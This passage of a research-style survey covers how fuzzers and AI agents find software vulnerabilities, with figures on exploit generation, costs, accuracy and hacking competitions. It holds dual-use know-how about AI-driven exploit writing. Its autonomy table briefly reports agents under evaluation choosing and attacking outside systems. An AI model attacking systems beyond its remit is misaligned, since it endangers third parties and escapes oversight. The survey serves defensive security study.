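The decline is also less smooth than it appears in the averages. In projects with more than 200 bugs, Ding and Le Goues often saw long slow periods interrupted by sudden bursts. A quiet year in a fuzzing campaign can mean that the fuzzer is stuck and has not yet reached some of the code.

Just over half of the bugs in the study mainly threatened availability, for example by making the program hang or crash. Only 2% were writes past the end of a buffer, the kind of bug that can most directly let an attacker run code. The researchers could link only 98 of the bugs to CVE entries, so a fuzzed project may have fixed hundreds of bugs, some of them severe, that never appeared in the public catalogue.

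### What fuzzers still miss

A fuzzer tests only the code that its harness calls. Google pays rewards for OSS-Fuzz harnesses that cover at least half of a project's code, so a project can qualify with up to half of its code untested. Coverage can also shrink without anyone noticing. Görz and colleagues quote a 2024 security review of curl, whose developers "had accidentally drastically shrunk the fuzzing coverage a while back". Across 342 projects, however, they found that average coverage declined only slightly over several years, although about 5% of harnesses lost more than five percentage points within six months of their last update.

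Some programs have no public fuzzing. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examined libkrun, a program that runs small virtual machines. Libkrun had no published CVEs, but its developers ran no fuzzer on it and no academic study had covered it. The paper excluded libkrun from its ranking of vulnerability histories because the empty record was not evidence of safety.

Fuzzers can miss flaws that depend on rare combinations of state. Sheng and colleagues give checksums and multi-stage handshakes as examples of conditions that keep fuzzers out of deeper code. Repetition is another problem, because coverage measures often ignore how many times a loop runs. An input that runs a loop 60,000 times may score no higher than one that runs it six times, so coverage does little to steer the fuzzer towards higher counts. This may explain how automated tests could run the faulty line in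 FFmpeg five million times without triggering the 16-year-old flaw, which requires a single frame divided into 65,536 slices, when real video uses only a handful.

Bugs that depend on timing are at a further disadvantage because OSS-Fuzz usually ignores a crash it cannot reproduce, unless the crash keeps coming back. Ding and Le Goues found that 86% of the unreliable bugs OSS-Fuzz did report were still unfixed.

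Some logic errors neither crash the program nor trigger a sanitizer. For example, a file server might let one user read another user's private files even though every memory access is valid. The problem extends to programs where the eventual danger is memory corruption. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) cites the team behind V8, Google's JavaScript engine, as saying that the engine's vulnerabilities are rarely plain memory errors and are mostly logic errors that an attacker can turn into memory corruption. Park and Yun's AI agents found 40 bugs in V8, including three duplicates, in about a month.

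Fuzzers can catch some logic errors if people give them another way to recognize a wrong result. *Finding regressions with syzkaller* (Vyukov, 2021) proposed running the same random program on two versions of a kernel and comparing the results. A difference may reveal a mistake that causes no crash. The method cannot reveal an error that both versions share, so it is better suited to finding new mistakes than old ones.

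### How far the comparison with AI search holds

Carlini and colleagues concede that fuzzers helped attackers find vulnerabilities faster when people first deployed them at scale. They point out that AFL and OSS-Fuzz are now important defensive tools. They expect language models to "eventually" follow the same course, mainly because defenders can search new code before shipping it, but warn that attackers could have the advantage in the meantime.

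The history of OSS-Fuzz supports part of this. Defenders ran the same kind of tool that attackers could run, found most of the old bugs it could detect, and then caught many new ones within days. Defenders can use an AI system in the same way, and it can check its findings with the same sanitizers, which matters because false reports waste developers' time. When Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6, all of them proved to be real. Nobody can count how many flaws attackers found by fuzzing and kept to themselves, so the claim that fuzzing favoured defenders overall is plausible but not measured.

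It also took a long time, and it happened only where somebody did the work. Twenty-six years passed between Miller's study and the launch of OSS-Fuzz. In 2026 Miller and two colleagues tested current human-written versions of ten standard Linux utilities and found 19 distinct crashes and hangs in eight of them (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026, *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*). They had reported one of the crashes, in a command-line editing library, in 2022. Plain random testing found three memory errors in the file viewer `less`, which their AFL++ set-up could not run because it needs a terminal. These utilities are not the most attractive targets, and a hang is seldom a security problem, but the bugs were still there after free testing tools had been available for decades.

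Fuzzers differ most from AI models in leaving exploit development to people. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in OSS-Fuzz projects and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level, its highest, once. Claude Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, full control over which instructions the program executes, on ten separate, fully patched targets.

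The ability to write exploits is more useful to attackers than to developers. A working exploit helps a developer see which bugs are urgent, but an attacker can't do without one. When only a few experts could write exploits, projects could leave many crashes unfixed at modest risk, and many did. Ding and Le Goues counted 5,148 public OSS-Fuzz bugs without a verified fix, which had been open for a median of 437 days. OSS-Fuzz normally publishes a bug after 90 days even if nobody has fixed it. About half of the 5,148 bugs were unreliable and many of the rest were probably harmless, but an AI system that can write exploits makes it much easier to find the dangerous ones.

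Repair is also a likely bottleneck. By Anthropic's announcement in April 2026, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. The search had run for only about a month, and people were checking the most severe reports before sending them out, so the figure is a poor guide to how many will eventually be fixed. It does show that discovery can run far ahead of repair, and finding a flaw first protects nobody if an attacker also finds it before the patch arrives.

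Fuzzers also improved slowly enough for a cleared backlog to stay fairly clear, but AI models may improve too quickly for that. On the 7,000 entry points, Opus 4.6 caused crashes of the two lowest levels in roughly 250 to 275 cases, and Mythos Preview in 595. Even if Mythos Preview crashed every target that Opus 4.6 did, more than half of its crashes were at entry points where Opus 4.6 had caused none. Developers who had fixed everything Opus 4.6 found in that test would have had a second backlog when Mythos Preview arrived.

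## How AI systems search code for vulnerabilities

AI systems search for vulnerabilities mainly by reading source code, guessing where it could go wrong, and running the program to test the guess. Published results are hard to compare because one total may include every flaw a model suspected and another only those that outsiders confirmed.

### One agent per file

Carlini and colleagues used the same simple set-up for all the flaws they described in April 2026. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access, and ran Claude Mythos Preview there through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model read files and run commands. The search has five steps:

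1. The model ranks each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1. A file that reads raw data from the internet or checks who a user is might get a 5.
2. Separate agents start on different files, beginning with the highest-ranked. Each reads the code and forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong.
3. The agent runs the program to test its hypothesis, adding debugging code if necessary, and goes back to reading if the test fails.
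4. It finishes by stating that it found no bug, or by writing a report with a proof of concept and instructions for reproducing the fault.
5. Another agent reads the report and judges whether the bug is real and important enough to matter. This removes bugs that are technically valid but affect almost nobody.

People come in after that. Professional contractors check the most severe reports before Anthropic sends them to the software's developers.

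Giving each agent its own file keeps hundreds of them from finding the same bug. It also sends agents into code that human experts skip because they assume someone has already checked it. Carlini and colleagues think this is one of the main lessons of their work, and it suggests that a good reputation can discourage people from searching. Because agents read the files in ranked order, the money may run out before they reach the low-ranked ones, and a search that finds nothing is then evidence only about the files they read.

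The method can work without published source code. For closed-source programs, the model reconstructs plausible source code from the compiled version, searches it, and checks possible vulnerabilities against the compiled version. The method doesn't always need tools either. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how Heelan found a zero-day in ksmbd, a file server inside the Linux kernel, with OpenAI's o3 model, which only read the code and could not run anything. But Heelan was already auditing ksmbd, so a person had chosen where to look.

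### Starting from a recent change

Big Sleep, an agent developed by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of zero-day researchers, used a narrower search in 2024. Its developers were interested in variant analysis, the search for flaws that resemble one already found and fixed. Attackers kept exploiting such variants, and fuzzing wasn't catching them. The developers also thought the language models of the time would do better with a concrete starting point than with an open-ended search.

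They tested the agent on SQLite, a widely used database engine. They collected recent changes to its code, removed the trivial ones, and gave the agent each remaining change and the programmer's description of it. The agent then searched the current code for related problems that the change might have left unfixed.

The successful run shows why it helps to let an agent run the program. The agent started with a vague idea that SQLite mishandled certain query conditions. Its first test failed because the build lacked a module the test needed, so the agent switched to a built-in feature. The program then crashed, but the bug was slightly different from the one the agent had in mind and only loosely related to the original change. The agent explained the bug much more clearly after the crash than before.

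OpenBSD's auditors do something similar by hand when they reread old code for each new class of flaw. Variant analysis is efficient, but it reveals little about flaws that are unlike anything in the project's history. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes an agent that combines the two approaches. When first connected to a project, the agent scans its history for existing problems, then checks each new change against the whole codebase.

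### OpenAI's chain of agents

In November 2026 OpenAI published the results of running a longer chain on the Linux kernel to find privilege escalation flaws. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes how scout agents and analyst agents divide the work of discovery. Later stages validate each candidate, assess whether it is exploitable, and write a patch. The agents' names suggest that the scouts choose which code to read and the analysts examine it, much like the ranking and the per-file agents in Anthropic's set-up. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber.

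According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026), OpenAI's agents began with 2,308 possible flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them in isolated environments. They built 1,169 working exploits. After accounting for variants of the same flaw, OpenAI counted 948 distinct vulnerabilities. The tests used a standard Linux distribution with its security protections switched on. Researchers still review the results before the kernel's maintainers receive them.

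Okta's *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026) describes how the company, which makes login software, scanned hundreds of its code repositories with two models and four chains, or sequences of steps. Different chains were more likely to find different types of vulnerability. If that is true in general, a clean result from one chain is weaker evidence that code is secure than it looks, even against an attacker who uses the same model in a different chain. Okta accepted duplicate findings, more checking and possibly more false positives in return for the wider search.

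### Why reading finds flaws that fuzzing misses

Big Sleep, for example, found a flaw in how SQLite handles a field that normally holds a column number. A value of −1 in that field refers to the row's ID instead, but one function did not allow for this. It used the number to calculate a position in a small array, so a value of −1 made it write to memory before the start of the array.

Someone who reads the code and learns about the special value can check whether each function that uses the field handles it. A fuzzer has to produce a query that uses the right feature and also sets a condition on the row ID, and coverage gives it little sign that it is getting closer. Google Project Zero tried to rediscover the flaw using AFL with starting inputs that contained the necessary keywords, but AFL had not found it after 150 hours of processor time. The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw is similar, because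 the value that means "no slice" is also a possible slice number.

Fuzzing with a different setup might also have found the SQLite flaw that Big Sleep found. The OSS-Fuzz harness for SQLite left out the feature that contained the flaw, and another harness used an older version of the function that did not have the mistake. The fuzzer AFL is also poorly suited to database queries, because most of its mutations break the grammar and SQLite rejects them immediately. Big Sleep's developers thought that a fuzzer built specifically for SQLite would probably be at least as effective as their agent. Part of the agent's advantage was that it could work on the ordinary program without anybody first writing a good harness for the right piece of code.

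Reading code has a more basic advantage over fuzzing for logic errors, because many of them cause no crash or sanitizer report. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can reliably distinguish what code is supposed to do from what it actually does. For example, it can identify that a login function should let in only authorized users, and so detect a path that lets in others.

### Memory errors have a mechanical check, but logic errors do not

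Language models sometimes give convincing descriptions of flaws that do not exist. Memory errors are easy to check without relying on the model's explanation, because the agent can build the program with a sanitizer, run its proof of concept and see whether the sanitizer reports an error. Carlini and colleagues had found no false positives in their FFmpeg search when they wrote, and they give ease of checking as one reason for concentrating on memory errors. Published AI discoveries therefore probably underrepresent logic errors.

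The check confirms that a memory error happened in a test build, but this doesn't by itself show that the software people use is vulnerable. The SQLite crash came from a debugging check that developers leave out of release versions. Google's researchers had to work out separately that the release version would corrupt memory in a way an attacker could probably exploit.

An agent can demonstrate what a program does, but to identify a logic error, somebody still has to decide whether the program should do it. Carlini and colleagues mention a weakness in Linux where the kernel deliberately reveals one of its internal memory addresses to ordinary programs. This is a vulnerability only because another defence depends on keeping such addresses secret. Aardvark first writes a threat model that describes a project's security objectives, then compares the code with it in later steps. Because Aardvark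 writes this description itself, a mistake in it can produce a false report or hide a real flaw.

For some simple security rules, a working exploit is enough to prove a violation. If a program started by an ordinary user gains full control of the machine, the kernel has failed, whatever the error. OpenAI's Linux run could use this test because it looked for privilege escalation. Trying to exploit a flaw can also correct a wrong judgement about its severity. Carlini and colleagues might have dismissed a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system after reading the code, because a standard defence should have blocked any exploit. Mythos Preview's exploit worked because the defence did not cover the vulnerable function. But a failed attempt is weak evidence of safety, since a better attacker might succeed.

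### False positives and severity ratings

Lbath and colleagues found that the share of AI reports confirmed as correct ranged from about 5% of those curl received in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library. The low figure mostly reflects who was sending reports, since anybody could ask a chatbot for a bug and forward the answer unchecked. By 2026, curl's maintainer was describing a high volume of good reports.

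The share of an agent's reports that are correct also depends on the program it searches. Suppose an agent makes 40 correct reports and four mistaken ones on one program, so that 91% are correct. On a program with almost no flaws left, the same agent might again make four mistakes but find only one real flaw, so that only 20% are correct. Similarly, independent firms confirmed 90.6% of Mythos Preview's assessed findings overall, but only one of its five findings in curl was real. A low confirmed share can therefore mean that the search was poor or that the program had few flaws.

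Anthropic's best-known accuracy figure for Mythos Preview measures how often expert contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings. They reviewed 198 of its reports and gave exactly the same rating in 89% of them and a rating within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues use this to estimate that the remaining findings include over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

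The 89% measures how often the model's severity ratings exactly matched the experts', not how often its findings were real. A model can invent a flaw and rate it consistently, or find a real one and overrate it. The 198 reports were also not a random sample of everything the model suspected, because Anthropic sent the contractors the most severe findings after the filtering agent and its own staff had reviewed them. Selecting severe findings makes exact agreement easier. If 80% of the flaws in a sample are critical, a model that calls everything critical will agree with the experts 80% of the time. The figure therefore supports the ratings of the flaws that Anthropic selected for reporting, but it is weaker support for extrapolating to thousands of others.

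Filtering out minor bugs is also risky, because AI models can link several of them into a serious attack. Epoch AI reports that both Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, noticed this ability in Mythos Preview.

Checking the models' findings still takes a lot of skilled work. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a programme in which engineers from the security company Trail of Bits work full-time with OpenAI's models on 19 open-source projects. Besides looking for flaws, the engineers have had to build procedures to remove duplicates, filter out false positives and correct severity ratings.

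### Counting the cost of the whole search

Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw in a run that cost under $50, one of about a thousand runs that together cost under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. Anyone trying to repeat the result on another system would have to pay for the failed runs too.

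If each run costs c and has a probability p of finding a flaw of the desired kind, the expected cost of the first success is c/p. In the OpenBSD search, c was at most $20 on average. One flaw this serious in a thousand runs suggests a p of 1 in 1,000 and an expected cost of $20,000. But one success is weak evidence about p. If the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for p would extend from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, so the expected cost could be anywhere from about $4,000 to $800,000. The cost per flaw also depends heavily on what counts as a success. Spreading the $20,000 over the search's several dozen other findings as well gives a few hundred dollars each.

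OpenAI's Linux run allows a better estimate because it had many successes. It cost $1.21 million, and Radar Digital gives $1,279 as the average for each exploitable vulnerability, including the cost of the failures and the patches. Dividing the same total by the number of results at each stage gives very different prices:

| What counts as a result | Number | Share of the total cost |
|---|---|---|
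| Possible flaw | 2,308 | about $525 |
| Flaw reproduced | 1,724 | about $700 |
| Working exploit | 1,169 | about $1,040 |
| Distinct exploitable vulnerability | 948 | $1,279 |

A July run with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost $513,690 and found 166 distinct vulnerabilities, or about $3,090 each. The October run cost a little over twice as much and found almost six times as many, even though developers had spent three more months fixing the kernel. Each further flaw normally costs more to find as a search grows, so the lower cost per vulnerability is good evidence that the later system was better, though it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model rather than other parts of the system.

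These figures cover only the use of the models, not the work of the engineers who built the chain or the people who checked its results. An attacker can skip some of that checking and all of the patching, and may stop at the first usable exploit. Published prices are also likely to come from successful searches. Carlini and colleagues do report one partial failure. In several thousand scans of Linux, Mythos Preview found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but could not turn any of them into a working remote exploit. An estimate of the discovery rate has to include that effort as well.

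### How much of the work people still do

"The AI found it" can describe a model that picked one suspicious line for an expert, or a system that went from a whole program to a finished patch. Lbath and colleagues separate these cases with a scale based on the levels used for self-driving cars. It measures the part of a task that is left to people:

- **A0:** the system contributes nothing.
- **A1:** it advises a person who does all the work.
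- **A2:** it carries out particular steps that a person specifies.
- **A3:** it plans and runs the whole task, but a person sets up each target or helps when it gets stuck.
- **A4:** it completes the task on a given target without any human intervention.
- **A5:** it chooses its own targets and works across many of them for long periods.

Having a person check the results afterwards does not lower the level. In Anthropic's search, people chose the program and checked the reports but did not help the agents in between, so the search is A4.

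A second scale measures correctness by the share of a system's results that hold up. At C0, most are wrong, and the autonomy level doesn't count. C1, or "capable", means most are right. C2, or "expert", means they are right as often as an expert's results, or about nine times in ten if nobody has published a rate for experts. C3 requires the same accuracy in code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years. This is harder because when a program has fewer real flaws, mistakes make up a larger share of the reports.

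Lbath and colleagues scored four tasks: finding a vulnerability, validating it, patching it and validating the patch. The table lists some of the main steps on their map.

| Date | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A2, capable | Models write harnesses or draft fixes inside procedures that people designed |
| 2024 | A3, capable | Agents such as Big Sleep plan the whole search and find zero-days |
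| May 2025 | A3, expert | Maintainers confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs reported by the agent RepoAudit |
| June 2025 | A4, capable | Bug bounty programmes accepted 72% of 886 closed reports from the agent XBOW |
| August 2025 | A4, expert | A system for Android apps had a confirmed share of 97% |
| October 2025 | A4, capable, for patching | Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects |
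| April 2026 | A4, capable, with open weights | Chrome confirmed vulnerabilities found by an agent using Kimi K2.5 |
| May 2026 | A4, expert in audited code | Independent firms confirmed most of Mythos Preview's assessed findings |
| July 2026 | A5, capable | OpenAI agents under evaluation chose and attacked outside systems |
| October 2026 | A4, expert, with open weights | 94.5% of reports made with DeepSeek V4 Pro on one codebase were true |

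By October 2025, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AI agents had found, validated and patched real vulnerabilities without human help.

The map needs to be read with some care because AI agents gathered and scored most of the evidence, which two of the researchers then reviewed. When these two first scored 16 of the map's entries themselves, they agreed with the agents on the autonomy level of only ten. They then wrote clearer rules and had the agents rescore everything, after which they agreed on the highest level in 15 of 16. Some of that improvement is to be expected, because the new rules described the researchers' own preferences. The dates for finding and validating flaws are fairly robust. Excluding claims that developers made without checkable details moves the date for A4 only from June to August 2025. With the same claims excluded, agents did not reach A4 at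 checking their own patches until September 2026.

The correctness scale has a larger gap when used to judge a security record, because it doesn't count the flaws an agent misses. Lbath and colleagues measured the share of reports that are right because nobody knows how many flaws a system misses in real software. A cautious agent that reports one obvious flaw and overlooks fifty others scores 100%. The scale therefore measures how reliable an agent's reports are, but not how much to trust the agent when it reports no vulnerabilities. Estimating that requires a test on code with known flaws, such as an old release or a program with flaws inserted deliberately.

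## Competitions and leaderboards

The organisers of a hacking competition can count the flaws that AI systems miss if they planted the flaws themselves. In the usual format, capture the flag, competitors attack specially prepared programs, and each successful attack reveals a hidden string, the flag, which they hand in for points. The score measures how many prepared problems a competitor solves in a limited time. It is much weaker evidence about finding flaws in software that people have searched for years, because a newly planted flaw has a T of zero in the survival model and none of the easy flaws have been removed yet.

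### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the first all-machine hacking tournament in August 2016. The seven finalists were cyber reasoning systems, programs that find, prove and patch vulnerabilities without human help. They played for more than eight hours on custom software that nobody had analysed before, and each had to repair flaws in its own system while looking for flaws in its opponents'. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize.

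The organisers of the human contest at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, then invited Mayhem to play against people. Mike Walker, who ran DARPA's programme, said that any finish except last place would be shocking (DARPA, 2016).

### The rules of the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real open-source programs written in C and Java. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account, written with access to the finalists' code and the organisers' database. Taesoo Kim of the winning team co-wrote it, though many of its findings are unflattering to all the teams.

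In the final, a system received either a whole program or a recent change to one. It could earn points in four ways:

- **Proof:** an input that triggers the flaw, worth up to 2 points.
- **Patch:** a fix that stops the flaw and keeps the program working, worth up to 6 points.
- **Assessment:** a verdict on whether a bug report from another tool is right, worth up to 1 point.
- **Bundle:** a claim that particular proofs, patches and reports concern the same flaw, worth up to 7 points if it is right and as many points lost if it is wrong.

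Proofs, patches and assessments lost value steadily, falling to half their initial value at the deadline. The organisers then multiplied each challenge's total by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of the system's submissions that were accurate.

A system that immediately proves a flaw, patches it and links the two earns 2 points for the proof, 6 for the patch and 4 for the bundle, or 12 in all. A system that only proves the flaw earns 2. The score therefore mostly measures repair, and a team could be excellent at finding flaws and still finish low. The penalty for wrong submissions is also small. If half are wrong, the 12 points become 11.25, but an open-source maintainer who had to read all the wrong ones would probably tolerate fewer.

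For the final, the organisers took programs from OSS-Fuzz so that the systems had ready-made harnesses. The 48 challenges, drawn from 24 projects, contained 63 flaws. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, basing them on old, published vulnerabilities but making them new so that language models could not have memorised them. A few were real flaws that nobody had yet reported. Thirty of the flaws were in short, recent changes of 163 to 1,407 lines, which gave the systems a rough location to search.

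### The results of the semifinal and the final

The semifinal took place in August 2024. According to DARPA (2024), nearly 40 systems searched versions of five programs: the Linux kernel, SQLite, the web server Nginx, and two Java programs, Jenkins and Apache Tika. They found one real bug in SQLite, which helped inspire Google's Big Sleep search of the same program. Seven teams advanced to the final and won $2 million each.

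In the final, which ended in August 2025, the seven systems ran for about 143 hours, and their builders could not intervene. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one system | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one system | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
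| Average time to a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

Many accounts of the final give lower percentages. CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* reports that teams found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. These figures come from the prize ceremony, where the programme's manager showed slides with 54 of 70 flaws found and 43 patched (Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). The organisers later recounted and decided that there had been only 63 planted flaws, according to an editor's note on DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The numbers of flaws found and patched did not change, so the correct figures are 86% and 68%. DARPA's page mistakenly gives 68% as the share of identified flaws that the teams patched, which is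 80% (43 of 54).

The improvement since the semifinal is large, but the programs, flaws, budgets and rules all changed between the two rounds. In the semifinal, for example, a system could submit a patch only for a flaw it had found itself.

DARPA also reports that the systems analysed 54 million lines of code. This total seems to include a program's lines once for each challenge built on it. Zhang and colleagues count about 9.6 million lines in the 24 projects. Wireshark, a network analysis tool, accounts for 4.9 million of those lines and appeared in seven challenges.

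The best-known cost figure is about $152 per successful task, where a task is a proof, a patch, an assessment or a bundle. Carney gives the total spending as $359,000. At $152 each, that would cover about 2,360 successes, more than seven teams could have had even if each had proved, patched and bundled every known flaw. The average must therefore count duplicates or leave out some of the spending, and it is not the price of a new vulnerability. The winner, Team Atlanta, spent about $103,000. It earned 79.6 points for proofs worth at most 2 points each, so it proved at least 40 flaws. Even with patching included, each cost at most about $2,600, which is cheap compared with skilled human labour.

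The 43 patches passed the organisers' tests, which included every proof that any team had submitted against the same flaw. These tests are good, but they can't catch every incorrect patch. Zhang and colleagues had two other AI agents patch the planted flaws, then had people review the patches that passed the automatic checks. The reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's. Some rejected patches put an arbitrary limit on an endless loop instead of fixing its cause, and others stopped the crash but changed what the program did. The contestants' patches were mostly better, but incorrect ones were still common.

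The real flaws are more relevant to a security record than the planted ones, because they had survived in software that people use. DARPA counted 18 real flaws, six in C and 12 in Java, and 11 patches, all in Java. Zhang and colleagues list 25 flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched, and do not explain why their figures differ from DARPA's. Only two of the 25 are buffer overflows. Most of the others are integer overflows or flaws that let an input make a Java program run out of memory. Developers would want to fix these, but they seldom give an attacker control of a machine.

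### Fuzzers and language models in the leading systems

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, ran almost every available technique in parallel. Its fuzzers and language-model agents passed promising inputs to each other, so a fuzzer could start from an agent's failed attempt. Eight different agents wrote patches, and the system stopped once one produced a patch that passed the checks.

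Trail of Bits split the work into fixed steps and used language models only where it thought conventional tools fell short, mainly to write patches and fuzzer inputs. It avoided the most expensive reasoning models. Even so, it was the only finalist that spent more on language models than on computing.

Theori, a company with staff in the US and South Korea, relied mainly on language models and used fuzzing as support. Its agents and a conventional code analyser listed suspected bugs, other agents ranked them, and further agents tried to reach each suspicious piece of code and make it fail.

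42-b3yond-6ug mostly used fuzzers and gave language models only minor jobs, such as writing starting inputs, yet it had the second-largest proof score.

| Team | What led the search | Points for proofs | Points for patches | Accurate submissions | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Fuzzers and models together | 79.6 | 171.0 | 91% | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | Fixed steps, with models filling gaps | 52.4 | 100.9 | 89% | 219.4 |
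| Theori | Models, with fuzzers assisting | 54.3 | 101.6 | 44% | 210.7 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Fuzzers | 70.1 | 14.2 | 89% | 105.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability and accuracy decided the result, so the table should not be read as a ranking of methods. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Trail of Bits' system showed no activity after the third, and Theori's showed none after the fourth. Team Atlanta built most of its lead after its rivals had stopped. Theori would have come second without its accuracy penalty of 16.3 points, and 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch score because of a bug in its patch submission code. Systems also missed easy flaws for mundane reasons. Building Wireshark filled up their disks, and one planted flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that checked a proof once discarded it.

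Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the planted flaws were to find by running ordinary parallel fuzzing for up to six hours, using only the harnesses that could reach a flaw. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws (30 of the 40 in C, but only 4 of the 23 in Java). The organisers had deliberately made many of the C flaws easy, to test patching. Zhang and colleagues think a system that did no more than apply basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

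The main reason not to apply the 86% to hardened software is that, in a project OSS-Fuzz tests every day, fuzzers would probably have caught most of those 34 flaws soon after they were written. The other 29 are a better guide to what is left after years of fuzzing, and the competing systems found 22 of them. They did so mostly because language models could work out what a valid PDF file looks like, or what text would still be dangerous after the program had decoded it. However, 15 of the 22 were in recent changes, where there was little code to search. No human expert had reviewed any of the 29 before the contest.

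A later experiment bears more directly on how well old security records hold up. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that all seven systems were largely unusable outside their original teams because their code depended on cloud services that DARPA had shut down. They rebuilt Team Atlanta's system to run locally and tried it on eight projects that OSS-Fuzz tests continuously. It found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them of high severity. That is a modest number, but none of the bugs had been planted for the system to find.

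All of these results also come from old models. The finalists mostly used models such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and o3, so the final is a poor guide to what AI systems miss at the end of 2026.

### XBOW on HackerOne

HackerOne hosts bug bounties for many companies. In 2025 the AI agent XBOW, from a company of the same name, reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking. XBOW then ranked first worldwide for the second quarter, according to *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025). Unlike the flaws in a contest, the flaws XBOW reported were in live systems, and the companies that owned those systems judged the reports.

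HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins says in Telecomlive's *AI tool Xbow is one of America's best hackers* that the ranking measures reputation, which depends on how many vulnerabilities a participant has found and how important each one is. A participant can therefore rise by reporting many ordinary flaws. XBOW was well suited to this because it could scan thousands of web applications at once, and its developers built a scoring system to pick the targets with the best expected return.

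XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* breaks down the nearly 1,060 reports it had submitted. Companies had fixed 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303 as valid, but had not fixed most of them. They had marked 208 reports as duplicates, 209 as informative and 36 as not applicable. Another 158 were new or awaiting review. XBOW also writes that the companies confirmed every submission, but its own figures contradict this.

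Lbath and colleagues' acceptance rate of 72% for XBOW matches these numbers only if duplicates count as accepted, which gives 641 of the 886 reports that had received a decision. Counting duplicates is fair when testing whether the system was right, since a duplicate normally describes a real flaw. As a measure of new discoveries, the share is 433 of 886, or 49%. About a third of the real flaws that XBOW reported were already known, which suggests that it was often finding the same flaws as other searchers rather than flaws that people are unable to see.

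Over the 90 days before the company published its account, the owners of the affected systems rated XBOW's findings as follows:

| Severity | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 54 | 6% |
| High | 242 | 27% |
| Medium | 524 | 59% |
| Low | 65 | 7% |

So a third were serious, more than one would expect from a system that only collected trivial bugs. XBOW's security staff still reviewed every report before submission, because HackerOne's policy on automated tools required it. The system also had good automatic checks. For example, to confirm that a website would run an attacker's script, a program opened the page in a browser and checked whether the script ran. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* reports that Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work on XBOW, argues against letting a language model make that decision.

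The ranking is good evidence that one AI system could test far more targets than any individual researcher and still be right most of the time. But most of the targets were companies' websites, many of which had probably never been thoroughly audited. Spending four months on a single flaw in a well-defended hypervisor would barely improve a person's position in the ranking.

### Placings in live contests

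The cleanest recent comparison of hacking teams with and without AI is NeuroGrid, a contest that the training company Hack The Box held in November 2025. Both groups worked on the same 36 challenges. Teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of teams without it, but among the top 5% the ratio fell to 1.69. The best AI teams worked three to four times faster than the human teams. Yet the only team to solve all 36 challenges was human, and the best AI team solved 32 (Pogorelec, 2026, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*).

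By 2026 it was harder to compare AI with human teams, because the strongest teams had started using AI agents. In Hack The Box's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark that year, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered agents, as had 33 of the top 100. The agents' own accounts earned only 4.6% of the points. The median solve came 13.8 hours into the contest, compared with 26 hours two years earlier. Pogorelec does not attribute the faster solves to AI, since the challenges and participants had also changed.

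An AI system competed on its own in the final of Codegate, a Korean contest, in July 2026. KAIST, a research university, built it with the contest's organisers, and it entered by invitation (김 (2026), in *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승*). It finished 18th in the general division, for which 20 teams had qualified (박 (2026), in *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지*). It had been seventh during the first day, though the rankings were changing constantly, according to 김 (2026), in *[현장] "KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경*. A fast start and a weak finish would fit the pattern from NeuroGrid, but one contest is not enough to establish it.

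The 18th place also doesn't show how the AI compares with unaided people, because the winners used AI too. 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, attributes their success largely to how they combined several AI models.

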